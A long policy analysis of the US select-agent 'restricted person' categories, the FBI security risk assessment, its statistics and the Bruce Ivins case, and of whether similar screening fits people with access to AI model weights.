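# The "restricted person" list for dangerous pathogens, and whether it fits the people who handle AI model weights

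## What the law bars, and what it would mean to copy it for model weights

In United States law, a restricted person is someone who may not possess select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the federal government considers most dangerous, such as Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. Congress first defined restricted persons in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the definition now has nine categories. Some concern criminal records, drug use or mental health. One covers non-citizens without a green card whose home country the United States has formally found to support terrorism. Laboratories that hold select agents must submit the names of the staff who will handle them, and the FBI checks those names against government records. Anyone found to be in one of the categories is denied access.

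AI companies also want to protect their model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Many of the people who work with weights are foreign nationals, so if a company adopted the pathogen list, the nationality category would affect the company more than any other category.

### The nine categories

The current text is in section 175b(d)(2) of title 18, the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title. A restricted person is an individual who:

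- (A) is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- (B) has a conviction, from any court, for such a crime;
- (C) is a fugitive from justice;
- (D) unlawfully uses any drug that federal law controls;
- (E) is in the United States unlawfully;
- (F) has a past commitment to any mental institution, or a formal ruling that he or she is "a mental defective" (the statute's old phrase);
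- (G) either (i) is a national of a state sponsor of terrorism and is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or (ii) acts for the government or an official of such a country, or under their direction or control;
- (H) has a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces;
- (I) belongs to a terrorist organization, as immigration law defines one, or acts for it or under its direction or control.

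A restricted person who knowingly ships, receives or possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison. Congress exempted authorized US government activity.

The criminal categories are wide. Congress set the threshold by the longest sentence a crime can carry, not the sentence the judge imposed, so someone who got probation for a felony is still in (B). The text has no time limit and no list of relevant crimes, so a thirty-year-old fraud conviction counts the same as a recent weapons conviction. An indictment is enough to put a person in (A), although an acquittal or dismissal takes them out. Categories (F) and (H), like (B), depend on a single past event. The remaining categories depend on a person's current situation, and a person can leave them.

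Category (G)(i), the nationality bar, covers non-citizens who are nationals of a state sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents (green-card holders), who are lawfully admitted to live in the United States indefinitely. A state sponsor of terrorism is a country that the Secretary of State has formally found to have repeatedly supported international terrorism. The finding must still be in effect, so the Secretary can widen or narrow the bar without a vote in Congress. If three colleagues were born in the same listed country, and one is now a US citizen, one has a green card and one is on a work visa, only the one on the visa is a restricted person, however long she has lived in the United States and whatever she thinks of the government she left. The bar also covers refugees from a listed country who do not yet have green cards, and apparently other non-citizens without green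 cards who hold a second passport from a listed country.

Category (G)(ii), by contrast, applies to any individual, including US citizens, and depends on what the person does. An American who secretly works for a listed government is a restricted person, but (G) doesn't cover one who secretly works for any other government. Of the nine categories, only (G)(ii) and (I) concern whom a person is working for. The others rely on a record or a status, on the theory that such people are more likely to misuse a pathogen or lose control of it.

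### From a crime to a screening rule

Congress built this system in three steps, and the order explains some of its oddities.

Since 1990 it had been a federal crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, which meant that prosecutors had to prove a purpose. The *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001) added two offences. One covered possession of an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justified. The other, the restricted-person offence, depended only on who held the material, whatever their purpose. The 2001 list had eight categories, (A) to (H). Category (G) then contained only the nationality bar and did not mention people who work for a listed government. The section that created the list did not require laboratories to check whether anyone was restricted, so an employer had no duty to find out that a worker was committing this crime.

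The duty to check came with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002, usually called the Bioterrorism Act. Its main provisions are now section 262a of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. That section requires a laboratory to register with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), decide which staff have a legitimate need to handle select agents, send their names to the government, and refuse access to anyone the Attorney General identifies as a restricted person. Congress also made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, for anyone to possess a select agent without registration.

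The third step was the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which added (G)(ii) and (I). For the three years before that, working for a listed government did not make a US citizen a restricted person.

The 2004 law also contained a drafting mistake that anyone writing a similar statute about AI could learn from. Congress defined the pathogens by citing two numbered sections of HHS's regulations instead of listing them in the criminal law. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) recounts that HHS rearranged its regulations three months later and moved part of the list, including ricin, to a section the statute did not mention. In February 2017 a Georgia man, William Christopher Gibbs, went to hospital after trying to make ricin and getting it on himself. Investigators found a bottle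 in his car whose contents tested positive, and prosecutors charged him with unregistered possession. In September 2018 a federal judge dismissed the indictment because, on the plain words of the statute, ricin was not a select agent. The same definition governs the restricted-person offence, so on the judge's reading a restricted person who possessed ricin would not have committed that offence either. Congress corrected the reference in July 2019, fourteen years after HHS moved ricin.

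AI models change much faster than the list of dangerous microbes, so a law that identified the protected weights by a fixed reference to another document would probably go wrong sooner than the pathogen law did.

### "Deny" and "limit or deny"

A laboratory's staff go through a records check called a security risk assessment. The Attorney General, in practice the FBI, runs each name through criminal, immigration, national security and other federal databases. The law allows this only to see whether the person falls into certain categories. HHS then tells the laboratory whether the person may have access, and also tells the person if access is denied. Under the current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, an approval lasts at most three years.

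The categories in that check go beyond the nine. Section 262a has a further group, made up of people whom any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of one of three things:

- committing a crime on the federal list of terrorism offences, which, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, includes offences with biological weapons, radiological devices and anti-aircraft missiles;
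- knowing involvement with an organization that engages in terrorism, or with any other organization that engages in intentional crimes of violence;
- being an agent of a foreign power, which is a term from US surveillance law (50 U.S.C. 1801) for a person who acts for a foreign government or group.

Laboratories must "deny" access to restricted persons. They must "limit or deny" access to the suspected group only if the Secretary of HHS, after consulting the Attorney General, decides that this is appropriate. Under the regulation, approval "will be denied or revoked" for people in the nine categories and "may be denied, limited, or revoked" for the suspected group. The nine categories are therefore a mandatory bar, which excludes everyone in them, and the suspicion provision is a discretionary bar, which lets an official limit or deny access case by case. In the regulation, HHS added another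 discretionary ground, for any case where action is necessary to protect public health and safety.

The discretionary bar matters more for espionage. Suppose that a researcher secretly reports to China's intelligence service. China is not on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, so (G) covers neither its nationals nor people working for its government. If the FBI reasonably suspects the connection, however, HHS can cut the researcher off as a suspected agent of a foreign power. That ground isn't limited to listed countries, because surveillance law counts any foreign government as a foreign power, and it can apply to a US citizen too. By contrast, HHS must refuse a doctoral student on a visa who is a national of a listed country, even if she has no tie to its government and no agency suspects her of anything. It has no discretion to make an exception for her.

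The discretionary bar can exclude only people whom some agency already suspects. It is also hard to contest. A person refused access may ask HHS for a review and then go to court, but HHS may consider evidence that the person never sees if disclosing it could compromise national security or an investigation. A judge may read the same documents in private and may order the government to give the person a summary. A mandatory bar usually leaves less to dispute, because a conviction or a nationality is a matter of record.

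Congress did not think that the nine categories always had to be mandatory. Some select agents threaten only animals or plants, and the Department of Agriculture regulates those under a companion law from 2002, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*. For these agents even a restricted person faces only the "limit or deny" rule, and the regulation on plant agents, which FindLaw reproduces, has the matching phrase "may be denied". The restricted-person offence in section 175b does not extend to them either, because it covers only agents on HHS's list. Where an agent threatens both people and livestock, as anthrax does, the bar is mandatory again. So the same list of disqualifiers has operated in both forms side by side since 2002, and the choice between them followed the severity of the harm. (The farm law, incidentally, still has a wrong cross-reference of its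 own. For the restricted-person categories it refers to the paragraph of section 175b that defines "select agent".)

### The case for a screen on weights, and the choices in a copy

Most users of an AI company's model send prompts and get answers back, while the company keeps the model on its own computers, filters what goes in and out, and can close an account. Weight access is the ability to read or copy the weights themselves. A person who copies them can run the model on other machines, train the safeguards out of it, and pass it on, and the company cannot recall the copy. A stolen culture of bacteria can also multiply, but a laboratory that counts its vials may notice that one is missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Passwords and network defences do little against staff, who have permission to be inside, and this is the reason to consider screening people. Screening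 may not be the best remedy, though. A company can also cut the number of people with weight access or require two people to approve any large transfer, and these controls work on insiders of every nationality, including those who turned bad after passing a screen.

Copying the pathogen rules for model weights would require deciding what counts as access. Under the regulation, a person has access if he or she possesses the agent or has "the ability to gain possession". The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* applies this to people who enter a registered laboratory. Anyone who could get at the material needs a security risk assessment, but someone whose duties are too limited to allow that does not. At an AI company, the same test would exclude the sales staff and most users of the model. It would include engineers who have no current permission to read the weights but could grant it to themselves,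 and perhaps the administrators of the storage systems. The company could have to screen many more people than those who work on the weights.

The pathogen programme also applies stricter checks for more dangerous agents, which a rule that copied only the nine categories would miss. For the most dangerous, known as Tier 1, *Select Agents and Toxins* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the laboratory to assess each person's suitability before granting access and continuously afterwards, including through reports from colleagues. Staff with unescorted access to smallpox virus need a Top Secret clearance. HHS may, but need not, refuse to register a laboratory if a person who owns or controls it is in one of the nine categories. A rule for weights could likewise apply the strictest checks to the most capable models, but somebody would have to decide which models those are and keep revising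 the answer, as HHS does for pathogens at least every two years.

US export rules restrict a different group of foreigners than section 175b does. They apply to any "foreign person", which broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, and the company may need a licence. Export rules can apply to nationals of far more countries than (G)(i) does, but they leave out refugees without green cards, whom (G)(i) covers. They also allow for a licence, whereas (G)(i) allows no exceptions. An AI company with staff from dozens of countries would lose very different people depending on which approach Congress chose.

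There is still an argument for the nationality bar. A government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, for instance through family at home, and a database may not show this until it is too late. A rule based on nationality is cheap to run and requires neither prior suspicion nor an official's judgment of character. But the state-sponsor list records findings about terrorism, and Congress chose it in 2001 to keep germs from terrorists. Theft of an AI model is more likely to interest a competitor or a government with the computing power to use it, and the list was not made with either in mind. The bar also shuts out everyone from a listed country to stop the few, if any, who would steal.

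Each disqualifier must therefore be judged by whether it would have stopped the people who took protected material or tried to, and by how many people who posed no danger it would have kept out. The next question is whether it should be mandatory, as for Ebola, or discretionary, as for a germ that attacks only plants.

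## How the pathogen list has worked since 2003

The FBI has run security risk assessments since April 2003. By July 2024 it had completed 88,536 and found 500 people to be restricted, fewer than six per thousand assessments, according to its slides for laboratories, *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). The FBI did not break down the 500 by category. In the years with a published breakdown, most of the restricted people had a criminal conviction or an immigration problem. One was a suspected agent of a foreign power, and one was a national of a state sponsor of terrorism.

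### The check, step by step

Every registered laboratory has a "responsible official", an employee who answers to the government for compliance and submits the names of staff who will have access to the pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), then issues each person an identifying number. According to the program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the person next fills in an FBI form, the FD-961. The responsible official reviews and signs it, and the laboratory sends it with two fingerprint cards to an FBI office in Clarksburg, West Virginia. Besides scientists, the program's list of job roles for applicants includes IT staff, janitors, and shipping clerks.

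Applicants give their name, date of birth, Social Security number, address and employer. They also answer questions about the categories in the law, including convictions, drug use, immigration status and mental health history.

FBI analysts then search for records that contradict or complete those answers. They compare the fingerprints with the FBI's criminal files and with files from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Canadian police. They search by name for warrants, no-fly listings, immigration records, mental health records from the military and Veterans Affairs, and denied gun purchases. They also search the FBI's classified databases. If a record is unclear, they look for the court papers.

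The FBI's pathogen analysts do not interview anyone. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) compared their check with the investigation for a Top Secret clearance. Clearance investigators spoke to applicants, spouses and references, and verified jobs, education and credit history. The FBI analysts did none of this, but they searched some databases that clearance investigators did not routinely use, including one on foreign terrorists and one on immigration status. In October 2003 a Defense Department official asked to exempt 400 people who already had clearances from the check. An interagency working group refused because the Bioterrorism Act allowed no such exemption.

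The FBI sends the result of its check to CDC or APHIS, which decides on access. In 2005 the Inspector General found that most checks took 45 days or less, but gathering court or psychiatric records could take up to six months. The person files a new form when the three-year approval runs out.

Between renewals, the FBI gets an automatic notice if the person is arrested. It also enrols every foreign-born applicant in a Homeland Security service that sends an alert when the person's fingerprints turn up there again. Enrolment is based on place of birth, so it includes naturalized US citizens, whom the law's nationality category does not cover.

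The programme started badly. Applications were due on 11 April 2003, and the FBI had received only 11 percent of them by then. Of the 9,720 that arrived before the November compliance deadline, 41 percent were incomplete, often because they lacked legible fingerprints. Less than two weeks before that deadline, the FBI replaced 18 experienced temporary staff with nine permanent staff who needed training. At the deadline, 3,855 applications were still pending. CDC and APHIS had amended their rules to let people with complete applications keep working provisionally, but 908 people with incomplete ones could not lawfully handle the material. The backlog took until June 2004 to clear. AI companies would face a similar backlog if the government required screening before it had the staff to do it.

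Before the Bioterrorism Act required the check, fewer than half of the laboratories ran background checks on staff with access to select agents, and fewer than 20 percent of state and university laboratories did.

### Whom the check has excluded

The Inspector General published a breakdown for the first 21 months. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual reports begin with 2015, and the number of restricted people was between 10 and 30 each year through 2020. The table adds the program's figures for 2021 to 2024.

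| | Apr 2003–Dec 2004 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 53 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Unlawfully in the US | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Mental health ruling or commitment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Under indictment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fugitive | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonorable discharge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| National of a state sponsor of terrorism | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
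| Suspected agent of a foreign power | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| **People restricted** | **72** | **22** | **16** | **17** | **18** |
| Approvals | 11,830 | 4,057 | 3,861 | 2,796 | 4,210 |
| Appeals | 20 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Appeals won | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

(The reasons add up to slightly more than the people in two of the columns, because a few people fell into more than one category. The 2003–04 appeals run to January 2005.)

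From 2021 to 2024, about one person was found to be restricted for every 200 approvals. The rate among first-time applicants is probably higher, since the approvals include renewals for people who had already passed. About half of the 73 people restricted in those four years had a conviction, and about a quarter were, in the FBI's judgment, in the country unlawfully.

These figures cover only people whom a laboratory nominated. The rules are public, and a laboratory has little reason to nominate someone who is sure to fail. An Iranian postdoctoral researcher on a visa would probably learn from the job advertisement or first interview that she was ineligible, and so would never be counted. The single case under the state-sponsor bar is therefore weak evidence of how many people that bar keeps out. By the end of 2004, according to the Inspector General, applicants or laboratories had also withdrawn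 1,080 requests, 15 times the number of people the FBI had restricted. The Inspector General gave no reasons for the withdrawals, but some of these people may have expected a refusal.

The category most relevant to theft by a foreign government is the suspected agent of a foreign power. The Inspector General counted the suspicion grounds together with the statutory list and found one suspected agent. The later tables cover only restricted persons in the strict sense, so they would not show whether HHS has since used its discretion to cut off a suspected agent. They would include anyone who failed for working for the government of a state sponsor of terrorism or for a terrorist organization, and they show nobody in either group from 2021 to 2024.

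### Appeals, and ways out of a category

An applicant who fails the check has 180 days to appeal in writing, must state the facts on which the appeal is based, and remains restricted while it is pending. In the early years, the applicant generally bore the burden of proof, and the FBI set no limit on the number of attempts. In at least one case, the FBI reversed a finding it had earlier upheld.

Applicants won 6 of the 20 appeals that the Inspector General counted, and 4 of the 15 from 2021 to 2024. That is a fairly high share for a check that consists of matching people to records. Anyone designing a similar check for AI companies should expect some findings to be wrong or out of date and provide a quick way to correct them.

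HHS cannot waive any of the nine categories for a human pathogen, but a person can leave some of them. Besides an acquittal, a dismissal or a new green card, there are these ways out:

- Someone with a felony conviction can persuade the state or local government to expunge the record, which means removing it from the databases, and can then appeal.
- For marijuana, the FBI looks at use or arrests within the past year, so a person can wait. Living in a state that has legalized the drug makes no difference.
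- A person without lawful immigration status can obtain it. The one successful appeal in 2021 came from someone who did so.

Expungement depends on state law and on having the time and money to pursue it, so one person can be barred while another with the same conviction is not, for reasons unrelated to pathogens. *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a report by the National Research Council of the US National Academies, recommended keeping the security risk assessment but widening the appeal, so that officials could consider the circumstances behind a disqualifying fact as well as whether the fact was correct. Congress has kept the disqualifying categories mandatory.

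A restricted person does not necessarily lose their job. The program allows such a person to enter a room where select agents are kept if the laboratory has locked away or removed the agents and an approved colleague escorts the person throughout. An AI company could make a similar arrangement more easily, because much of its work does not require a copy of the weights.

### Effects on research and on foreign scientists

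Many microbiologists feared that the new laws would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* by tracking papers published on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital germ that is not a select agent.

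Dias and colleagues found that select agent research grew after 2002, with more papers, more researchers and new authors still joining. The work did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. The largest effect was on cost, as US research funding per paper rose to roughly two to five times its earlier level.

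Joint papers by US and non-US authors became more common for Ebola but less common in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The access rules matter least for that part of anthrax research, which suggests that some of the change had other causes.

The cost figure is also hard to interpret. Federal money for biodefence rose steeply after the 2001 attacks, and some of it paid for new laboratories or for work that took years to reach print, so papers per dollar would have fallen for a while under any rules. The laws also brought in registration, inspections, inventories and physical security along with the personnel check, and a count of papers cannot separate their effects. The study is decent evidence against the prediction that screening would drive researchers out of the field, but much weaker evidence of how much screening itself held back research.

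The personnel check creates specific obstacles for foreign scientists. An applicant must be physically in the United States with a valid visa or a green card. According to the form's instructions, if a person files before arriving, the immigration search will find no record of legal entry and the FBI will classify the person as restricted. A visiting scientist with a three-month project could therefore spend half of it waiting, unless the program speeds up the case, as it may for a short visit by a prominent researcher. The FBI also refuses people whose only document is a work permit, reasoning that a permit gives a right to work but no immigration status.

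Some of the people in the "unlawfully in the US" row may have been legally employable but lacked the required papers at the time. The reports do not give a number. An AI company under the same rules would have to keep some people it can legally employ away from the weights, and it could not get its staff in other countries screened.

The number of people with approval rose from 8,367 at the end of 2021 to 8,902 at the end of 2024. The annual reports group these people by type of employer and don't give nationalities, so they don't show whether the share of foreign scientists is growing or shrinking.

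### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In August 2008 the Justice Department and the FBI said they held Bruce Ivins solely responsible. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, mostly on anthrax vaccines. He had died of an overdose a week before the announcement, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court has tested the case against him.

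Part of the evidence against Ivins is disputed. FBI scientists found that mutations in the mailed spores matched those in a flask in his care. In 2011 the National Research Council concluded that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. Other people had access to the flask too. The Justice Department, which closed the case in 2010, also relied on other evidence, including the late hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory before the mailings. Several of his colleagues continued to believe he was innocent.

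Even if Ivins was innocent, the case bears on the list because of his history and how it was handled in the check. He had a long record of psychological trouble. In emails to a former colleague in 2000, he described paranoid and delusional thoughts that he could not control. Around that time he was under psychiatric care and taking medication. He also admitted to breaking into sorority houses years earlier because of an obsession with one sorority, for which he was never prosecuted. After his death, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts led by Gregory Saathoff reviewed his sealed medical records with a federal judge's permission. The panel reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if the Army had known of it when he was hired.

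The check did not exist in 2001, so it could not have prevented the mailings. But Ivins kept working with anthrax for years after it became compulsory in November 2003. Army scientists were not exempt, even if they held clearances, so he must have been approved. If the FBI's investigators were right that he sent the letters, the FBI's analysts approved him to work with anthrax after the attacks.

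None of the nine categories fitted him:

- He had no conviction and was not under indictment, and the burglaries had produced no case.
- He was an American by birth, so the immigration and nationality categories did not apply.
- No formal mental health ruling or commitment before 2008 has come to light, and outpatient treatment does not count, however alarming the things a patient tells the therapist.

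The analysts were also unlikely to learn of Ivins's treatment. In 2005 they routinely searched only the mental health records of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and Ivins was a civilian who saw private practitioners. Otherwise they relied on the applicant's own answer. When an applicant admitted having been in a mental institution, the analysts had to find out whether the stay was voluntary, and some institutions were reluctant to tell them.

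The discretionary bar on people suspected of a terrorism offence did eventually fit Ivins, but only once investigators suspected him, years after the letters. In November 2007 FBI agents searched his house, and the institute took away his access to its containment laboratories. In July 2008, when he no longer had any access, he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers, and the police took him to hospital for a psychiatric evaluation.

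A wider mental health category, covering anyone who had ever seen a psychiatrist, would have excluded Ivins. It would also have excluded many harmless people and given every scientist a reason to avoid treatment. Ivins was worrying because of things he said and did, and the people who knew about them were therapists and a few friends.

The case also shows why the program's record on theft offers little reassurance. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents from 2021 to 2024, and between six and nine losses a year, most of them inventory errors. But an inventory would not reveal that someone had taken a little from a culture he was supposed to be using. In 2009, when Ivins's institute stopped most of its work to count its stocks, it found more than 9,000 vials that its database did not list.

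### What the government added afterwards

In January 2009, five months after the government named Ivins, President George W. Bush ordered a review of security at laboratories that hold select agents. The review recommended repeating the FBI check every three years instead of every five, a change that took effect in June 2011. *Security Risk Assessments*, a question-and-answer page from APHIS and CDC, attributes the change to the review and does not mention the Ivins case. More frequent checks catch a new conviction or an expired visa sooner, but they would have made no difference with Ivins because there was nothing in the records to find.

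The government also considered a programme closer to the military's "personnel reliability" programmes, in which supervisors and medical staff monitor people who handle nuclear weapons. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an outside panel that advises the government, opposed a national programme of that kind in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). The board found too little evidence that such measures stop insider threats to justify the burden on research. It preferred to strengthen existing practices and encourage scientists to raise concerns about colleagues.

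The eventual rules fell between these positions. In July 2010 President Barack Obama ordered agencies to single out the most dangerous agents, and in October 2012 HHS and the Agriculture Department required laboratories that hold these Tier 1 agents, which include anthrax, to assess the suitability of their staff. Each laboratory writes its own assessment procedure. It must also train staff in how to report concerns and give them a way to report their own problems as well as those of colleagues. At the end of 2024 these requirements applied to 119 of the 230 registered laboratories.

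In a suitability assessment, the employer rather than the FBI judges a person, based on conduct it can see, and no federal list defines who is unsuitable. An employer can act on a threat or a sudden change in behaviour long before either leads to a criminal record. It can also act on a grudge or a prejudice about where someone comes from, and an employee who loses access this way has not failed any check that the FBI could review.

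It is also unclear whether suitability assessment would have stopped Ivins. There were warning signs, and a colleague trained to report them might have done so. But Ivins was well liked at Fort Detrick, and in 2003 the Army gave him its highest award for civilian employees. The colleagues who defended him after his death might not have reported him.

The published figures also don't show whether the newer system works. Laboratories must tell the program why they end anyone's access, so the government presumably knows how often a suitability concern was the reason. But the 2024 annual report gives counts only for things like the FBI's check, inspections and shipments of each virus, and none for people a laboratory judged unsuitable.

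## Criminal records, drug use and mental health: the categories shared with gun law

Seven of the nine categories in the pathogen law repeat bars that Congress had already written into section 922 of title 18, which lists the people who may not have firearms. Several match the gun law almost word for word. Gun prosecutions are common, so judges have had to decide what the shared words mean, while the pathogen list has produced very little case law. A rule on access to model weights that copied the same phrases would probably lead to the same disputes over their meaning.

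### The two lists side by side

The table compares the gun provisions in the U.S. Code (2021) with the pathogen categories.

| Gun law (section 922) | Pathogen law (section 175b) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (n) Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | (A) | An indicted person may keep guns but not acquire or ship them. The pathogen law forbids possession as well. |
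| (g)(1) Convicted of such a crime | (B) | Gun law has exceptions that the pathogen law lacks. |
| (g)(2) Fugitive from justice | (C) | None |
| (g)(3) Unlawful user of a controlled drug, or addicted to one | (D) | The pathogen law leaves out "addicted". |
| (g)(4) Mental health ruling or commitment | (F) | None of substance |
| (g)(5)(A) Unlawfully in the US | (E) | None |
| (g)(5)(B) In the US on a nonimmigrant (temporary) visa, with some exceptions | (G)(i) | The pathogen law bars only nationals of state sponsors of terrorism, including some who are not on visas. |
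| (g)(6) Dishonorable discharge | (H) | None |
| (g)(7) Renounced US citizenship | – | Dropped |
| (g)(8) Under a restraining order for threats or violence against a partner | – | Dropped |
| (g)(9) Convicted of a domestic violence misdemeanor | – | Dropped |
| – | (G)(ii) Acts for the government of a state sponsor of terrorism | Added in 2004 |
| – | (I) Belongs to or acts for a terrorist organization | Added in 2004 |

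The difference in how the two lists treat visa holders would matter most to an AI company. An Indian engineer on a temporary work visa generally can't buy a gun in the United States, but she can work with Ebola virus if a laboratory nominates her and she passes the FBI's check. Congress may have made the pathogen restriction narrower because laboratories depended on foreign researchers. If AI companies copied the gun list instead, they would have to keep nearly everyone on a temporary visa away from model weights, whatever their nationality.

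The pathogen law is stricter in other respects. Gun law in principle allows the Attorney General to lift the ban for an individual, but the pathogen law has no equivalent.

### Criminal records

The pathogen law covers people convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, which is roughly the usual line between a felony and a misdemeanor. Some states have misdemeanors with longer maximum sentences, and gun law ignores a state misdemeanor if the maximum is two years or less. It also ignores antitrust offences and similar business crimes. The pathogen law has neither exception, so a price-fixing conviction disqualifies someone from working with ricin even though it doesn't disqualify them from buying a gun.

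The FBI explains how it reads the categories in the instructions for the FD-961. It revised the instructions in 2012, and *Federal Bureau of Investigation Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* sets out the new wording. A pardon, or a court order that sets the conviction aside, has the same effect as expungement. For category (A), a charge that a prosecutor files without a grand jury counts as an indictment, and so does a sufficiently serious military charge once it goes to a general court-martial.

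It is less clear whether a foreign conviction counts. In 1992 Gary Small shipped a water heater to Okinawa, and Japanese customs officers found two rifles, eight semi-automatic pistols and 410 rounds of ammunition in it. A Japanese court sentenced him to five years in prison. After his release he bought a gun from a Pennsylvania dealer, and federal prosecutors charged him under section 922(g)(1), which applies to anyone "convicted in any court" of a crime above the threshold.

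In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Small v. United States* (2005), five justices held, against three, that "any court" means any court in the United States. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote for the majority, began from the assumption that Congress usually legislates with domestic concerns in mind. He then gave reasons to distrust foreign convictions as a sign of danger:

- Some are for things that US law permits. Soviet law had made private business a crime, and Cuban law forbade propaganda against the communist state.
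- Some come from courts that Americans would not consider fair.
- Some are for minor acts that other countries punish heavily, such as vandalism in Singapore, which could bring three years in prison.

Breyer also found that counting foreign convictions would produce odd results. The exception for business crimes mentions only "Federal or State" offences, so a Canadian antitrust conviction would take away someone's right to a gun but a New York one would not. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought "any" included foreign courts. The majority conceded that someone who commits a serious crime abroad may well be as dangerous as someone who commits the same crime at home.

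The same reading might not hold for pathogens. The majority remarked that foreign convictions could seem especially relevant to a law about immigration or terrorism. The restricted-person list dates from the weeks after September 11, and several of its categories concern foreign nationals or terrorist groups. The odd results that troubled Breyer also mostly disappear, because the pathogen law has no exceptions for "Federal or State" offences. But Congress used the same phrase as in the gun law, and concerns about the fairness of foreign courts apply equally to both laws. The FBI counts foreign convictions, and its 2012 instructions, written seven years after *Small*, define the relevant crimes as "Any Federal, State or foreign offense" above the threshold.

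The FBI's reading seems better, though apparently no court has ruled on it. The question makes only a modest practical difference to laboratories, because HHS could use its discretion to refuse someone with a foreign murder conviction even if *Small* applied.

Foreign convictions matter more for an AI company, because many of its staff grew up abroad. Under the FBI's reading, an engineer who fled her country after a conviction for criticizing its government is a restricted person unless that government pardons her or a court there clears her record. A rule for weights could count a foreign conviction only if the same conduct would be a serious crime in the United States. The Supreme Court thought sorting foreign convictions this way would be too hard for judges and prosecutors, partly because people would not know in advance whether they could lawfully have a gun. A screening office has an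 easier task, since it reviews people one at a time and gives each an answer before they get access.

But the office would have to know about the conviction first. The databases that the FBI listed in 2012 all belong to US agencies, which would know about a foreign conviction only if the other country or the person had reported it. The FBI asks applicants to list every US state they have lived in since they turned 18, but does not ask for past addresses abroad. For an engineer who moved from Poland to the United States at 27, the check therefore depends mostly on her own answer for the years before she moved. A knowingly false answer can bring up to five years in prison if it is discovered.

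The conviction category thus affects staff who grew up in the United States more, because the FBI can find their records. A company could ask foreign staff for a police certificate from their home country. This would help identify ordinary crimes but not espionage, because a government that had recruited an engineer would be unlikely to record that on her certificate.

Some convictions are obviously relevant to model weights, such as those for stealing trade secrets, breaking into computers, defrauding an employer or blackmail, and few people would object to keeping someone recently convicted of one of these away from the weights. A fixed threshold is predictable and leaves officials no room for favouritism. It can also catch people whom a short list of relevant crimes would miss. Many US defendants plead guilty to a lesser charge, so a person who broke into a company's network may have a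 conviction with a harmless name.

The argument against the category is that it is too broad. Section 175b restricts someone convicted of felony drunk driving at 20 for life, just as it restricts someone convicted of computer intrusion. The FBI's published counts do not separate theft from an old assault, so they do not show how many of the people it restricted for a conviction were a danger to a laboratory. For model weights, a list of relevant offences that count only for a set period, with a person reviewing plea bargains, would probably keep most of the benefit and exclude far fewer people.

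Indictments call for different treatment, because the person may be innocent. But a trial can take years, and few companies would want someone to keep copying weights while awaiting trial for theft from a previous employer. Temporarily suspending that person's access to weights would harm them much less than losing their job would. Suspension makes less sense for charges unrelated to theft, deceit or violence.

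### Drug use

Category (D) applies to anyone who "is an unlawful user" of a controlled drug. The FBI defines this as a current user who takes the drug in a way that a physician has not prescribed. The person need not have taken it that day or that week, as long as the use is recent enough to suggest that it is continuing. FBI analysts may infer current use from any of the following:

- a conviction for drug use or possession within the past year;
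- several drug arrests within five years, if the latest was within the past year;
- a failed drug test within the past year.

The definition also includes people who have lost control over their drug use, although Congress left the word "addicted" out of the pathogen law.

Applicants must answer a direct question about drug use on the FD-961 by ticking "yes", "no" or "unsure". Before sending the form, the laboratory's responsible official must certify that he or she has discussed any issues with the applicant and that the answers to all the questions about the restricted-person categories are "no". An application from someone who admits to using marijuana will therefore not normally reach the FBI, which probably helps explain why the FBI restricts so few people for drug use.

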